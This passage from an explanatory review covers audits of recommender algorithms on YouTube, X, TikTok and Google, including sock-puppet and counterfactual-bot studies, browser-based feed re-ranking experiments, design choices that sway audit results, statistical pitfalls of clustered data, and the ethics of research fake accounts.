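Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, tested whether tracking people's reading on other sites changes what YouTube recommends. Each sock puppet first watched a sports video, because YouTube's homepage shows no recommendations to new visitors until they have watched something. It then read 20 news articles a day for five days and returned to YouTube after each round. Four groups read outlets ranging from the extreme left to the extreme right, a fifth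 read articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had marked as misinformation, and a control group read nothing. The researchers ran the experiment in Chrome with its default settings, which allow tracking, and again in Brave, a browser that blocks it.

The researchers have only preliminary results so far, from 100 puppets. They turned the text of each recommended video and of claims PolitiFact rated false into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely the two matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome after the puppets had read the news, but didn't rise in Brave.

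The contrast between browsers suggests tracking has some influence. But the change is tiny, and Chouaki and colleagues give no margin of error. A video that debunks a false claim also resembles the claim, so the puppets may simply have received more news on the same subjects. The researchers haven't yet measured whether reading left- or right-wing sites changes the politics of the recommendations.

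### Russian and Kyrgyz in children's recommendations

Many parents in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic, believe that YouTube is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Researchers spent about eight months with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek, and 70 of the 74 YouTube videos they saw children watch were in Russian. Their later study, *Empire Amplifier*, which treats Russian as a colonial language in Kyrgyzstan, used sock puppets to test whether YouTube was steering children towards Russian. This avoided monitoring real children on a large scale. The researchers ran the puppets on computers in Kyrgyzstan, and local students labelled the language of 10,741 videos by hand because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

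The first experiment recorded the homepage as a new visitor would see it, 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in the village of Kochkor. The recommendations were much the same in both places, with roughly equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz videos, even though nearly a quarter of people in Bishkek are native Russian speakers and hardly anyone in the region around Kochkor is. Russian videos had a slight lead in the village, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

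For the second experiment, the researchers translated 144 popular search terms into Kyrgyz and Russian. Kyrgyz searches brought up mostly Kyrgyz videos, and Russian searches mostly Russian ones. Some terms, such as "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", look the same in both languages, and for these YouTube heavily favoured Russian. The odds that a result was in Russian (the probability that it was, divided by the probability that it wasn't) were 4.8 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. Terms that interest children also brought up more Russian videos than terms that interest adults did, even with equal numbers of searches in each language.

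In the third experiment, each puppet watched ten videos and then browsed for eight steps. Those that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations throughout, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz. Only the Kyrgyz children's videos had no lasting effect. Kyrgyz led at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words had overtaken it. This supports the parents' fear that Kyrgyz loses out but fits less well with the study's emphasis on Russian.

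The researchers also tested a remedy in which a puppet watched Kyrgyz videos for adults before the children's videos, as might happen on a shared family phone. Kyrgyz then stayed ahead of Russian and English for all eight steps.

A shortage of Kyrgyz children's videos can't be the whole explanation, because just two channels offer more than 1,300 hours of them. Russian videos may still be more numerous or more popular, and the audit didn't establish the cause. The design also doesn't transfer easily to other countries. When the team repeated it in Algeria and looked for French videos, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran.

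### Holding behaviour fixed

A "child" in the Kyrgyz audit was a browser that had watched children's videos. Such a sock puppet can show how YouTube responds to that viewing history, but not how it treats someone it has classified as a child. Morosini and colleagues designed their audit of X to separate the information a platform has about users from what the users do.

As before, S is what the platform can see or infer about a user, which they call the signal. The user's way of reacting to posts is a policy (π). Let Y be the outcome of interest, say the share of political posts in the feed, and let E stand for its expected value, the average over many runs. The effect of changing the signal from s₀ to s₁ is then

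Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

The same π appears on both sides. Earlier audits mostly estimated something else:

E[Y | S = s₁, π₁] − E[Y | S = s₀, π₀]

Studies of real users do this because people of 55 and people of 25 behave differently. Sock-puppet studies do it because researchers usually create a type of user by scripting its behaviour. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose these are the expected shares of political posts in four feeds:

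| | Profile gives age as 25 | Profile gives age as 55 |
|---|---|---|
| User skips most political posts | 20% | 22% |
| User likes most political posts | 38% | 41% |

An account with a stated age of 25 that skips politics is shown 21 percentage points less political content than one with a stated age of 55 that likes it. Behaviour accounts for 18 of those points (38 − 20) and stated age for three (41 − 38). For accounts that skip politics, the higher age adds only two points. An auditor who compares only the first two accounts may conclude that the platform pushes politics at older people, because that comparison doesn't separate age from behaviour.

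Two accounts that follow the same policy may still click on different posts. If X shows the "older" account more politics, that account has more political posts to like, and its likes may bring in still more. Δ includes this effect. The TikTok pairs also followed the same rule of behaviour under two ages, but each pair had only one account per age, so it could not average out chance.

### 1,120 AI-driven accounts on X

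Morosini and colleagues needed behaviour they could copy exactly but that was less mechanical than a script. They wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, drawing age, gender, location, race and education from US census data and political outlook from a Pew Research Center typology. For every post, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to select whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, based on the persona's description.

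Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona's description, and three other groups of 20 differed from it in age, gender or location. The model always received the original description, so an account registered to a 70-year-old could still behave like a 35-year-old. X got the age from the date of birth, but it would have had to infer the gender from the display name and the location from the network address.

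The accounts ran for 24 days from election day, 5 November 2024. They had eight sessions a day, half in the algorithmic "For You" feed and half in "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order. Together they recorded over 200,000 exposures, or roughly 180 per account. Software then labelled the posts as toxic, political and so on, and the researchers compared the two feeds of each account:

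amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts (95% confidence interval) | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
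| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts had the largest increase, but they rose only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, while political posts rose from 38.0% to about 43.4%.

Right-leaning posts gained about equally with left-leaning and right-leaning personas. If X had been matching posts to each user's politics, they should have gained mainly with right-leaning personas, so the result suggests a general tilt, though the ranking may not be the cause. "For You" includes posts by strangers, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular across X in the weeks after Donald Trump's victory. The toxicity figures are also hard to compare between groups, because each group's baseline is its own "Following" feed. If the left-leaning personas followed politer accounts, the same number of toxic posts from strangers would produce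 a larger percentage increase.

The fixed-behaviour comparison was much less conclusive. Its outcome was the gap between the two feeds in percentage points. Averaged over all personas, only two of 18 estimated effects were statistically significant. An older age was associated with more toxic posts (+0.80 points), and a more urban location with fewer polarising ones (−1.60 points). Neither effect remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

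An average near zero can hide opposite effects. If X showed one persona three points more political content when its profile was older and another three points less, the average effect would be zero even though profile age had changed what both saw. The researchers therefore estimated 252 separate effects, one for each combination of persona, changed signal and outcome. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance alone. For all six outcomes, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect for any persona.

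This is reasonable evidence that X responds to such signals in some way, but 20 accounts per group are too few to show which users are affected or how. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory. The lack of an average effect for gender is especially hard to interpret, since X may never have inferred gender from the name.

Using a language model in place of a person matters less for the fixed-behaviour comparison, because the same model controls both sets of accounts and subtracting one result from the other removes any constant bias in its reactions. The model only has to behave realistically enough to trigger personalisation. Its bias can still distort the amplification figures, because a model that likes too many angry posts will train its feed to show more of them. All the accounts were also new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history.

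Other researchers are trying to make such audits easier to set up. In *AuditAgent* (2026), Su, Chen and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents run the accounts. The auditor demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping, and the agents learn to repeat them even when the layout changes. The auditor also chooses a platform, a risk and a set of personas. The agents learn the interface, build up a history and browse, and the system writes a report.

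The tests proposed by Su and colleagues flag a filter bubble if a topic's share of recommendations rises by more than a set threshold after an agent has consumed that topic. They flag unfairness if two topics that the agent consumed equally get very unequal exposure, and misuse of data if the mix of topics hardly changes after the user turns personalisation off. Su and colleagues present no audit findings yet. The thresholds will need to be set carefully, because any working recommender system will show people more of what they watch.

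### What fake accounts do to other people

Sock puppets involve deception. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often conceal that their accounts are fake to see how the platform responds in realistic conditions. Fake accounts can also breach a platform's terms of service, but whether they are lawful and whether they harm anyone are separate questions.

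Christian Sandvig, who helped to define the field, argued in a 2021 talk that online audits do less harm than offline ones. A landlord who shows a flat to a fake tenant loses working time, whereas a few extra accounts barely affect a large platform. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, object that this leaves out the platform's users, who have to read fake posts that can stay online permanently. They think one test advertisement among the many a user sees does little harm, but offensive posts planted in a self-help forum to test its moderation could do a lot. Clumsy audits can also make users suspicious and spoil later research.

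The risk from research accounts depends mostly on what they do. In a 2011 experiment on Facebook, 102 automated accounts connected with more than 8,000 real people who didn't know the accounts were fake. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* recommends ethics review for such studies and says researchers should tell the people involved afterwards.

The audits in this section were much less intrusive. Haroon and colleagues' puppets only watched videos, and a university review board exempted the study because it involved no human subjects. Morosini and colleagues' agents never posted, but they liked posts and followed people, and their likes were real signals to X's software in the weeks after an election. The TikTok researchers acknowledge that their bots may have inflated view and like counts, so they kept the number of bots small.

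In *Ethical Considerations when Employing Fake Identities in OSN for Research* (2013), Elovici, Fire and colleagues point out that fake accounts on online social networks (OSN) also use up the operator's resources, distort the statistics that advertisers rely on, and may appear as real people in other researchers' data. The paper recommends using passive accounts wherever these are sufficient and deleting all fake accounts when the study ends.

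Two studies mapped the staff of companies through Facebook. One used accounts that only read public profiles, while the other sent friend requests to employees. The friend requests uncovered up to 13.55% more employees, but both methods were about equally good at identifying the companies' leaders. The choice between passive and active accounts is harder when auditing a feed, because an account that never reacts to anything gives the platform little information for personalising what it shows.

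Elovici and colleagues also suggest that researchers register their fake accounts with the platform and ask for its approval. This would be more honest and save both sides trouble. It would suit studies of users better than audits of the company, because the company could give the registered accounts special treatment.

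## Can an outsider tell the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices?

Suppose 70% of the political posts in someone's feed lean right. The platform may be promoting such posts, or the person may have followed right-wing accounts and liked what they wrote. Often both are true, because a recommender system learns from clicks, and people can only click on what they are shown.

To separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices, an auditor needs a counterfactual, meaning what the same person would have seen had one thing been different. If a person's feed is 70% right-leaning, that figure alone doesn't show whether the recommender made the feed more or less one-sided. The recommender made it less one-sided if the feed would have been 80% right-leaning without it, and more one-sided if the feed would have been 50% right-leaning.

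Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from the user's own choices. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat. A shopper who needed a hat might have searched for one anyway. Earlier estimates that recommenders produce roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue came from counting such clicks.

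Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that the usual evidence about YouTube is always incomplete. Panels of real users record what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, while sock puppets record what YouTube offered but not what real people watched. The partisan recommendations that Haroon and colleagues recorded therefore don't show that YouTube makes anyone's viewing more partisan.

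### What Google showed and what people clicked

One approach is to record both what people are shown and what they choose. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) did this around the US elections of 2018 and 2020 in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, an early version of a paper that *Nature* published in 2023. Volunteers answered a survey and installed a browser extension that saved the first page of results whenever they searched Google. It captured 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which sites they visited overall.

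Each news site had a score from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were on this scale.

| Partisan gap in news sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

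For scale, 0.134 is the distance between Fox News (0.608) and Breitbart (0.742). Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and the gap widened when they chose what to read. In 2020, about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the clicks on unreliable sites.

The small differences in what Google showed people largely disappeared once Robertson and colleagues accounted for demographics and the wording of searches. They attribute the wording to the user, which is reasonable, but Google still determines which results those words bring up. If a loaded question brings up loaded sources, a different ranking could have returned better ones. The study shows that the results were less partisan than people's choices, but it can't rule out an effect of the ranking because it had no alternative version of Google for comparison.

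People's wider browsing doesn't purely reflect their own preferences either, since some visits may have begun with a link in a Facebook feed. The scores also apply to whole sites, so they miss differences between articles. The extension covered only desktop computers.

Evidence about audiences supports the same conclusion. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed people on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much the positions of each news site's visitors varied. The average variance was 3.59 among visitors who came through Google and 2.92 among those who came by other routes. Google may have caused the difference, or people may use it to find different kinds of news than they seek out directly.

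### Bots that start from a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to make the missing comparison for YouTube. They started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded by the research company Nielsen between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 viewing histories from this panel, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Such far-right histories made up only about 1% of the total, so the researchers deliberately included many more than a random sample would have.

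For each history, four bots signed in to Google accounts and watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar, and the last chose at random from the homepage. All four had given YouTube the same information up to that point. The researchers then calculated:

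preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive difference means that the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by accepting recommendations. The difference was positive on average for all three rules, and largest for the homepage. It was small for centrist viewers. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each additional far-right video among the first 60, so 20 more such videos widened it by 0.04 to 0.06, a substantial change on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08.

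Another experiment tested how long YouTube keeps recommending videos that match a viewer's old tastes after those tastes change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After 30 to 40 more videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history of 120 videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

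The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its software to recommend less "borderline" content. The bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days. "Far right" meant any channel more than two standard deviations to the right of the average.

A more basic difficulty is that the people in the panel built up their viewing histories with YouTube's recommendations switched on. If YouTube introduced someone to a far-right channel in 2020 and they kept returning to it, those later visits count in the experiment as the person's own preference. The experiment compares accepting every recommendation with ordinary use, which includes accepting some of them. Nobody knows what the same people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

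### A button that did nothing

Mozilla tested whether YouTube responds when people state their preferences outright. It had already used its RegretsReporter extension to study harmful recommendations with 37,380 YouTube users. Reports of regretted videos can reveal problems, but they can't show what YouTube would have recommended if people had acted differently. In its next study, from December 2021 to June 2022, Mozilla used the extension to run an experiment.

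In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos, and random assignment decided what the button did. In four groups it sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals, and in a control group it sent nothing. A sixth group didn't see the button. Of the 22,722 participants, 6,147 rejected at least one video.

The inert button made the comparison fair because the control group had also rejected videos. People who complain about recommendations may differ in many ways from people who don't, but the only difference between these groups was whether YouTube received their rejections.

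Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs of videos, each a rejected video and a later recommendation. They called the recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The rates in the middle column below come from Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, and the reductions come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
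|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Because a model had selected most of the pairs to include many likely matches, the 39% does not mean that two in five YouTube recommendations were bad. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates the rate at about 2.3% across all recommendations to the control group. The shares prevented may therefore also differ for ordinary recommendations.

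Whether the controls are inadequate, as Mozilla concludes, depends on what a click should achieve. Mozilla concedes that one click on one video need not remove a whole topic from the recommendations, and that people may go on watching similar videos. The clearest test is the "Don't recommend channel" control, because its meaning is obvious. It cut the rejected channel's share of later recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%, a large reduction but not the complete block its name suggests.

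The experiment gives good evidence of how YouTube responded to explicit feedback from these volunteers, but it can't show how unwanted videos got into their recommendations.

### Changing a feed inside the browser

Re-ranking a feed in the browser lets outsiders run experiments that otherwise only the company could run. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X to test whether hostile political posts affect how people feel about the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025.

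When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted it and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model picked out the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for violence. If a post expressed at least four, the researchers treated it as polarising. Such posts made up about 11% of the average feed before the experiment. The server then sent the feed back in a new order. The process took about three seconds, and the researchers added the same delay for participants whose feeds they did not change.

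The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They saw their normal feeds for three days, then had seven days of treatment. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than its control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted polarising posts that matched the participant's own politics, and exposure rose by 23%. The researchers had to take these posts from other participants' feeds because they could not access all the posts on X.

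Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer polarising posts made them 2.11 points warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). While people were scrolling, anger and sadness also fell by about four to five points with fewer of these posts and rose by about as much with more, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting change in emotions. Neither treatment measurably affected how much people used X.

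Random assignment makes it likely that the posts caused these changes. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few could have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Participants who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts.

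Piccardi and colleagues equate the effect with about three years of change in American polarisation. That comparison makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence allows, since they measured it only during the experiment and on the day after. The confidence intervals also come close to zero. All the participants used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content, so the effect may be smaller for other people.

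The researchers showed that ranking can change people's feelings. Because they tested a ranking of their own design, they did not show whether X's ranking makes people more hostile.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking without the company's help. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Random assignment switched the algorithm on for some of the first group and off for some of the second, which created two experiments.

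| Effect in percentage points | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The feed did not change people's party loyalty or their feelings about the parties in either experiment.

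The last row suggests an explanation. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Turning off the algorithm doesn't undo those follows, so the accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

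People who had turned off the default feed before the study may differ in other ways from those who kept it, which could also explain the asymmetry. Random assignment makes the comparison within each column of the table fair, but not the comparison between columns. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still play a part.

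The experiment also can't show which feature of the algorithm mattered. Besides promoting conservative posts, the algorithm added posts from accounts users didn't follow, favoured entertainment and cut the number of posts from news organisations by 58%. Unlike most participants in the re-ranking study, these users knew which feed they had. About 15% didn't report using it most of the time. X may also have changed its ranking since 2023.

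### Why the chronological feed is a disputed baseline

Cen and colleagues proposed the chronological feed as a baseline for audits, and Morosini and colleagues used it to calculate amplification for their AI-driven accounts on X. This baseline is practical because an auditor can collect the chronological feed and the algorithmic "For You" feed from the same user at the same moment. But if X's recommendations influence whom people follow, the chronological feed already contains some of the algorithm's effect, and the comparison may understate that effect. Even the AI-driven accounts could follow authors they had found in "For You".

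Chronological order isn't neutral either. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often, and it can be more one-sided than the algorithmic feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared both feeds for 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning Twitter users in February 2023. People on the same side were more likely to see the same accounts in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. On the usual measure of this sorting, where 0 means none, the chronological feed scored 0.15 and the algorithmic feed 0.06. But the algorithmic feed gave right-leaning accounts more reach and concentrated attention on fewer people. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in 179 of the 376 algorithmic feeds, compared with 94 of the chronological ones.

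Even the tilt is open to interpretation. It disappeared when the analysis accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether the account was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. Twitter may have been rewarding provocative behaviour, which was more common on the right, rather than right-wing politics. The distinction matters a great deal to a regulator investigating political bias, but hardly at all to a user who wants to know what the feed contains.

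Another baseline is what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues, who originally collected these feeds, found that the algorithmic feed contained more emotional posts and more attacks on the other side, though users didn't necessarily say they preferred such posts. "The user's own choice" is therefore ambiguous, because a person may click on an angry post and still wish the feed had fewer of them. A recommender that learns mainly from clicks won't account for that wish.

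### Where the results agree and conflict

Several of these studies suggest that much of the partisan sorting comes from users' own choices. On Google, strong partisans on opposite sides differed more in what they clicked than in the results they saw. Heavy viewers of far-right YouTube channels chose more partisan videos than the site recommended. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* cites a similar finding that sock puppets that ignored Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow built more uniform networks than those that accepted them.

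A feed can become less one-sided and still push in one direction, so the X experiment, in which the algorithm changed people's opinions, does not necessarily contradict this. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts shown to Democrats in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. An auditor looking for filter bubbles would conclude that the algorithm gave Democrats a slightly more mixed feed, while one looking for political bias would notice that the conservative share rose in both groups.

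Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also appear to conflict with Gauthier and colleagues' findings. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also found no detectable effect when they switched the algorithm off on X. They attribute this to the algorithm's effect persisting through the accounts people have come to follow, which could also be true on Facebook and Instagram. But their evidence comes only from X, and Facebook and Instagram may have had less political influence.

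The two experiments on X also got different results on hostility between the parties. Piccardi and colleagues changed it within a week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect after seven weeks. But they tested very different treatments. Piccardi's experiment hid nine-tenths of the most polarising posts, while Gauthier's changed the whole mixture of the feed, including the amount of news and entertainment. Both results can be right if ranking can change hostility but the difference between X's two feeds in 2023 was too small, or too mixed, to do so.

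The hardest disagreement to settle is about what counts as a choice. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat a person's viewing history as evidence of what the person prefers, and conclude that preferences matter more than YouTube's recommendations. But a recommender can help form that history. In the X experiment, people chose to follow conservative accounts more often after the algorithm had shown them more conservative posts. An outsider can measure the effect of changing one thing, such as a button, a ranking or a feed setting. To work out how much of an established feed is due to the user and how much to the algorithm, the outsider would also need to know what the user would have chosen without years of earlier recommendations.

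## How far can the results be trusted?

Audits of the same platform have reached opposite conclusions, most famously about whether YouTube leads people to extreme videos. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, screened 1,187 papers and kept 23 that tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead to problematic content, such as extremism, conspiracy theories or videos unsafe for children. Fourteen found that they did, two found that they didn't, and seven had mixed results. This tally can't settle the question, because the reviewers assumed all the studies were equally good, and only four had accounted for personalisation.

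### Opposite findings about YouTube

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) examined whether recommendations steer people towards the alt-right, and found routes that led there. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels in the same year and concluded that YouTube favours mainstream and neutral ones. Both teams recorded what YouTube recommends to a visitor with no viewing history. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) report in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that about 5% of the paths in the first study led from moderate to extreme channels, compared with 16% in Ledwich and Zaitsev's, even though the second study reached the more favourable conclusion about YouTube. The two figures probably aren't comparable, because researchers define "extreme" differently, but studies can clearly reach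 opposite conclusions without having opposite data.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), a study of real viewers, attributes most exposure to extremist channels to people who were already looking for such content. Haroon and colleagues cite an earlier report on 915 users, in which 9.2% had watched a video from an extreme channel, but fewer than 1% of the recommendations they followed led to one.

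*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes an "amplification paradox", in which audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, yet people rarely watch it unless it matches their preferences. Both findings can be true of the same software. The researchers who coined the term simulated two types of viewer. Viewers who accepted every recommendation saw more and more niche content, but when viewers chose according to their tastes, the recommender made niche content less prominent.

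### How much the design matters

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, tested the small decisions that go into an audit one at a time. Each sock puppet watched 32 training videos and a starting video, then followed recommendations for ten steps. The training videos were either fringe videos, averaging 25,000 views, or mainstream videos on the same topics, averaging 5.9 million. Puppets with different settings took each step within seconds of each other, and identical puppets ran alongside them to measure chance variation.

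The table shows how much each choice changed the average number of views of the recommended videos, after subtracting the difference between identical puppets.

| Choice | Effect in millions of views (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fringe or mainstream starting video, after mainstream training | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Fringe or mainstream starting video, after fringe training | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
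| Fringe or mainstream training, mainstream starting video | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| Fringe or mainstream training, fringe starting video | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
| First or tenth step of the trail | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) |
| Viewing history kept or cleared | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) |
| Signed in or cookies only | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Half or a quarter of each video watched | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) |

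One starting video generally mattered more than 32 training videos, and the step at which the auditor looked mattered even more. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they also came from a narrower range of channels. Two auditors following the same trail could therefore disagree about whether YouTube favours popular videos or leads viewers towards obscure ones.

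Chandio and colleagues also conclude that auditors can save money by using cookies instead of accounts and by playing only a tenth of each video. The evidence for playing less of each video is weak. With only four sets of five trails per setting, the confidence interval for watching half or a quarter of each video is wide enough to include an effect as large as the starting video's. On TikTok, watching time may be the strongest signal, so auditors shouldn't assume that this shortcut works on other platforms.

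### Testing audits on a simulated platform

Outsiders don't know how a real platform's ranking works, so they can't tell which audit is most accurate. To avoid this problem, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, built their own version of Twitter. They trained a model on volunteers' feeds and reactions to predict which tweets a user would like or retweet. The model then ranked 15 days of real tweets for 6,363 simulated French users, and the researchers compared the result with a chronological feed, as an auditor would.

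| Audit design | Median age of tweets, chronological feed | Median age of tweets, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts follow 10 to 100 others | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Accounts follow a realistic number | 47 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

An audit of Twitter would understate the effect of ranking if its test accounts followed too few people. It would find that ranking makes the tweets 1.7 times as old, when the figure for realistic accounts is nearly six. About three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the sock puppets in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60. Short sessions overstate the effect of ranking. The variety of authors was 40% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one for the first ten tweets, but only 30% lower for sessions of realistic length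 (a median of 30 tweets).

The way auditors group users can change the conclusion too. Across all the simulated users, ranking showed 70% more tweets by far-right members of parliament, which looks like a bias to the right. But far-left users saw 42% more tweets by communist members and 31% fewer by centrists, which looks more like a bias toward whatever each user already agrees with. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Ranking showed far-left users 34% more tweets from the far-left party LFI, but the number of them who saw at least one such tweet fell by 10%.

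These figures describe the simulation, not X. The simulation had no posts from strangers and didn't adjust feeds based on users' reactions to earlier ones. It does show that ordinary choices in an audit can change its result even when the ranking stays the same.

### False precision

For a 20% share of 1,000 recommendations, the 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points only if the recommendations are independent. But those shown to the same account tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds less information. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if items from the same account are no more alike than items from different accounts and 1 if they are identical. For m items per account, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula

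design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would carry the same information. With 100 recommendations from each of ten accounts and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 99, or 10.9. The 1,000 recommendations therefore carry as much information as about 92 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 8 points.

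| Accounts | Recommendations from each | Total | Equivalent independent items | Margin on a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | ±8.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | ±7.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 | ±3.4 points |

Collecting ten times as many recommendations from the same accounts barely reduces the margin of error, whereas spreading the same 1,000 recommendations over 100 accounts cuts it by more than half.

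Treating repeated observations of the same accounts as independent can be badly misleading, as Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) show in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. They tested claims that TikTok "shadow bans" political content, meaning that it quietly reduces its reach. Every hour for most of April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political issues, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they treated every observation as independent, pro-Palestinian videos seemed to reach fewer people per follower than pro-Israeli ones, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance (the p-value) was below 10⁻¹⁴⁶. When they compared accounts instead, the p-value was 0.81, which is no evidence of a gap.

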